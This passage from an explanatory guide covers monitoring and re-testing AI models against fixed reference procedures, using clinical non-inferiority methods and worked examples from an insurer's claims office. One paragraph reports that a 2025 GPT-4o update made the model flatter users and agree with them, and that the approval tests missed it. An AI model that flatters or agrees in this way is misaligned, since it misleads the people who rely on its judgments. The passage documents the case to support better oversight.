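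In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) used simulations to look for the conditions that cause erosion. Each simulated series began with a trial against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and they ran 1,000 series for each set of conditions. When each drug's effect stayed constant, ineffective drugs were rarely approved. When the share of patients who could benefit from the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, ineffective drugs were approved in up to 16.3% of series. Larger trials helped less than usual, and the rate still reached 10.2%. Erosion was also more likely when the first trial had overestimated its drug's effect, because every later comparison relied on that estimate.

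Software is more exposed than drugs because suppliers can change it often. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a diagnostic program whose maker kept proposing updates. In one simulation the updates slowly got worse, and in another they alternately improved and deteriorated. The table shows the program's final sensitivity, the share of true cases it detected. Its specificity was almost the same.

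| Rule for approving an update | Slowly worsening updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% |
| Test against the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Test against the original version | 78% | 75% |
| Test against every approved version, with stricter error control | 78% | 80% |

An organisation should require a candidate to pass against both the present system and a fixed original reference. Testing only against the original allows all later gains to be lost. If the claims office started at 90% and has since reached 95%, a candidate at 89% might pass that test but would lose 6 points. Losses can also build up over several versions if each is compared only with the last. If the office has slipped from 90% to 88%, a candidate at 86% might be acceptable compared with the present system but not with the original.

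When every proposed update was a large improvement, the stricter rule reached the same final sensitivity as testing against the last version, but average sensitivity along the way was about 2 points lower because approvals took longer. The rule failed when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. In that simulation, the program ended at 63%, compared with 77% for one that never changed. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic tests in between.

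The fixed reference should be a procedure that can be rerun, since an old score of 90% may come from easier cases. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by comparing all the treatment lengths in one trial. An organisation can do much the same by keeping every approved version of its software and running them all on the same new cases, though old software may stop working, and a human procedure survives only if people keep using it.

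### Keeping the comparison alive

The insurer could send a random 5% of its 4,000 monthly claims, or 200, through the old procedure. If the model saves 19 minutes a claim, this would cost about £1,900 a month in staff time, plus the cost of reviewing the answers. After a year, the insurer could compare 2,400 of these claims with a similar sample of the model's and estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 1.7 percentage points either way. After one quarter, the margin would be 3.4 points either way, which is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

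Assessors should take turns at these claims and shouldn't see the model's recommendations for them. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Each of the 24 assessors would handle about eight old-style claims a month, which may be too few to keep them in practice, so the office should also compare their accuracy with the 90% they achieved before the switch, on claims of similar difficulty.

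Keeping a group on the old practice is easy to justify when nobody is sure which method is better and a wrong decision costs a customer £150 that the company can repay. It would be wrong if the model clearly prevented deaths. A hospital in that position could still have staff record their own decision before they see the model's advice, or randomise only the cases near the cut-off, where the benefit is most doubtful. The housing department could let the inspector choose 30 of each quarter's 300 buildings and draw another 30 at random from the whole city.

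The office should write down what would make it go back, as it did for the trial.

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find 20 or more wrong payments in the month's sample of 200 model claims | Checks another 600 within a week, and goes back if more than 8% of those are wrong |
| The 95% interval in the yearly re-test shows that the model may be more than 3 points worse than the old procedure | Extends the test, or goes back if the whole interval lies below −3 points |
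| Accuracy on telephone claims falls below 82% | Sends telephone claims to assessors while it investigates |
| The system leaks customers' data or refuses a claim without an assessor | Stops using it the same day |

The office takes a second sample after the first alarm because it checks every month. If wrong payments stay at 6%, the chance of a false alarm is 2% in any one month but about 20% over a year.

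Going back also requires more staff. At 19 minutes a claim, the old procedure needs about 1,270 more staff hours a month, or nine full-time assessors. An office that has let those nine go can't return to the old procedure in a day, even if it planned to. It may be able to return to an earlier version of the model, if it has kept one that passed both comparisons.

### Changes that call for a new test

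A supplier can change a model without the customer doing anything. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering and more inclined to agree with users. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later wrote that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery.

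A claims office using a model with the same fault might find it accepting weaker excuses. The office should ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed and to give notice of changes. It should also keep about 700 old claims with known answers (the number needed earlier for a paired test with a 3-point margin) and use them to compare each new version with the present and original ones. These will show whether the model has changed, but the office also needs recent claims to see whether the work itself has changed. It should regularly replace some of the test claims in case the supplier or its own analysts start tuning the model to them.

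A change in procedure can matter just as much. If managers halve the time assessors get to confirm a payment, the combination of people and software that passed the trial no longer exists, even though the software is the same.

The result can also reverse when neither method changes but the mix of claims does. Suppose the model is right on 94% of online claims and 82% of telephone claims, while assessors are right on 92% and 85%. The model is ahead overall while telephone claims are below 40% of the total. They make up about 29% now, but a deal with a travel agency whose older customers prefer to telephone could push them past 40%. The office can calculate this limit in advance and plan a new comparison before telephone claims reach it.

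*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains why old and new results can't simply be combined in one running total. Earlier methods for controlling errors over many updates assume that all the data come from one unchanging population. After a large shift in that population, it is safest to restart the count.

### When better options become cheap

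A model can pass every re-test and still no longer be good enough, because something much better has become easy to get. Simon expected people to raise their aspiration levels when this happens, and the car buyer's formula gives the size of the increase. When each new version of the housing model took 8 violations' worth of staff time and the department planned to use it for a year, the aspiration level was 140 violations. If better tools reduce the staff time to 2 violations' worth, the level rises to 150. A version that finds 142 was worth keeping before, but the department should now look for another.

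The cost in the formula includes testing and switching, which may take as long as before. An AI coding tool might build a new ranking in an afternoon, but the department still needs inspections to find out whether it works. If building a version used to account for 6 of the 8 violations in the cost and now takes almost no time, the cost falls to about 2. If building accounted for only 1 of the 8, the level barely changes. Frequent switching also shortens the record of each version and gives worse versions more chances to pass by luck. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found many comparisons of stents and valves in which the new device had no clear advantage to make up for a possible loss of effectiveness. In software, too, being newer does not justify accepting such a loss.

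Opponents could use a rising standard to block every model, so the housing department should use the higher standard only to decide when to look for a better model. If the current model finds 142 and the standard is 150, the department has reason to try another version, but it should keep using the current model in the meantime. It should go back to the inspector's list only if the list would do better than the model.
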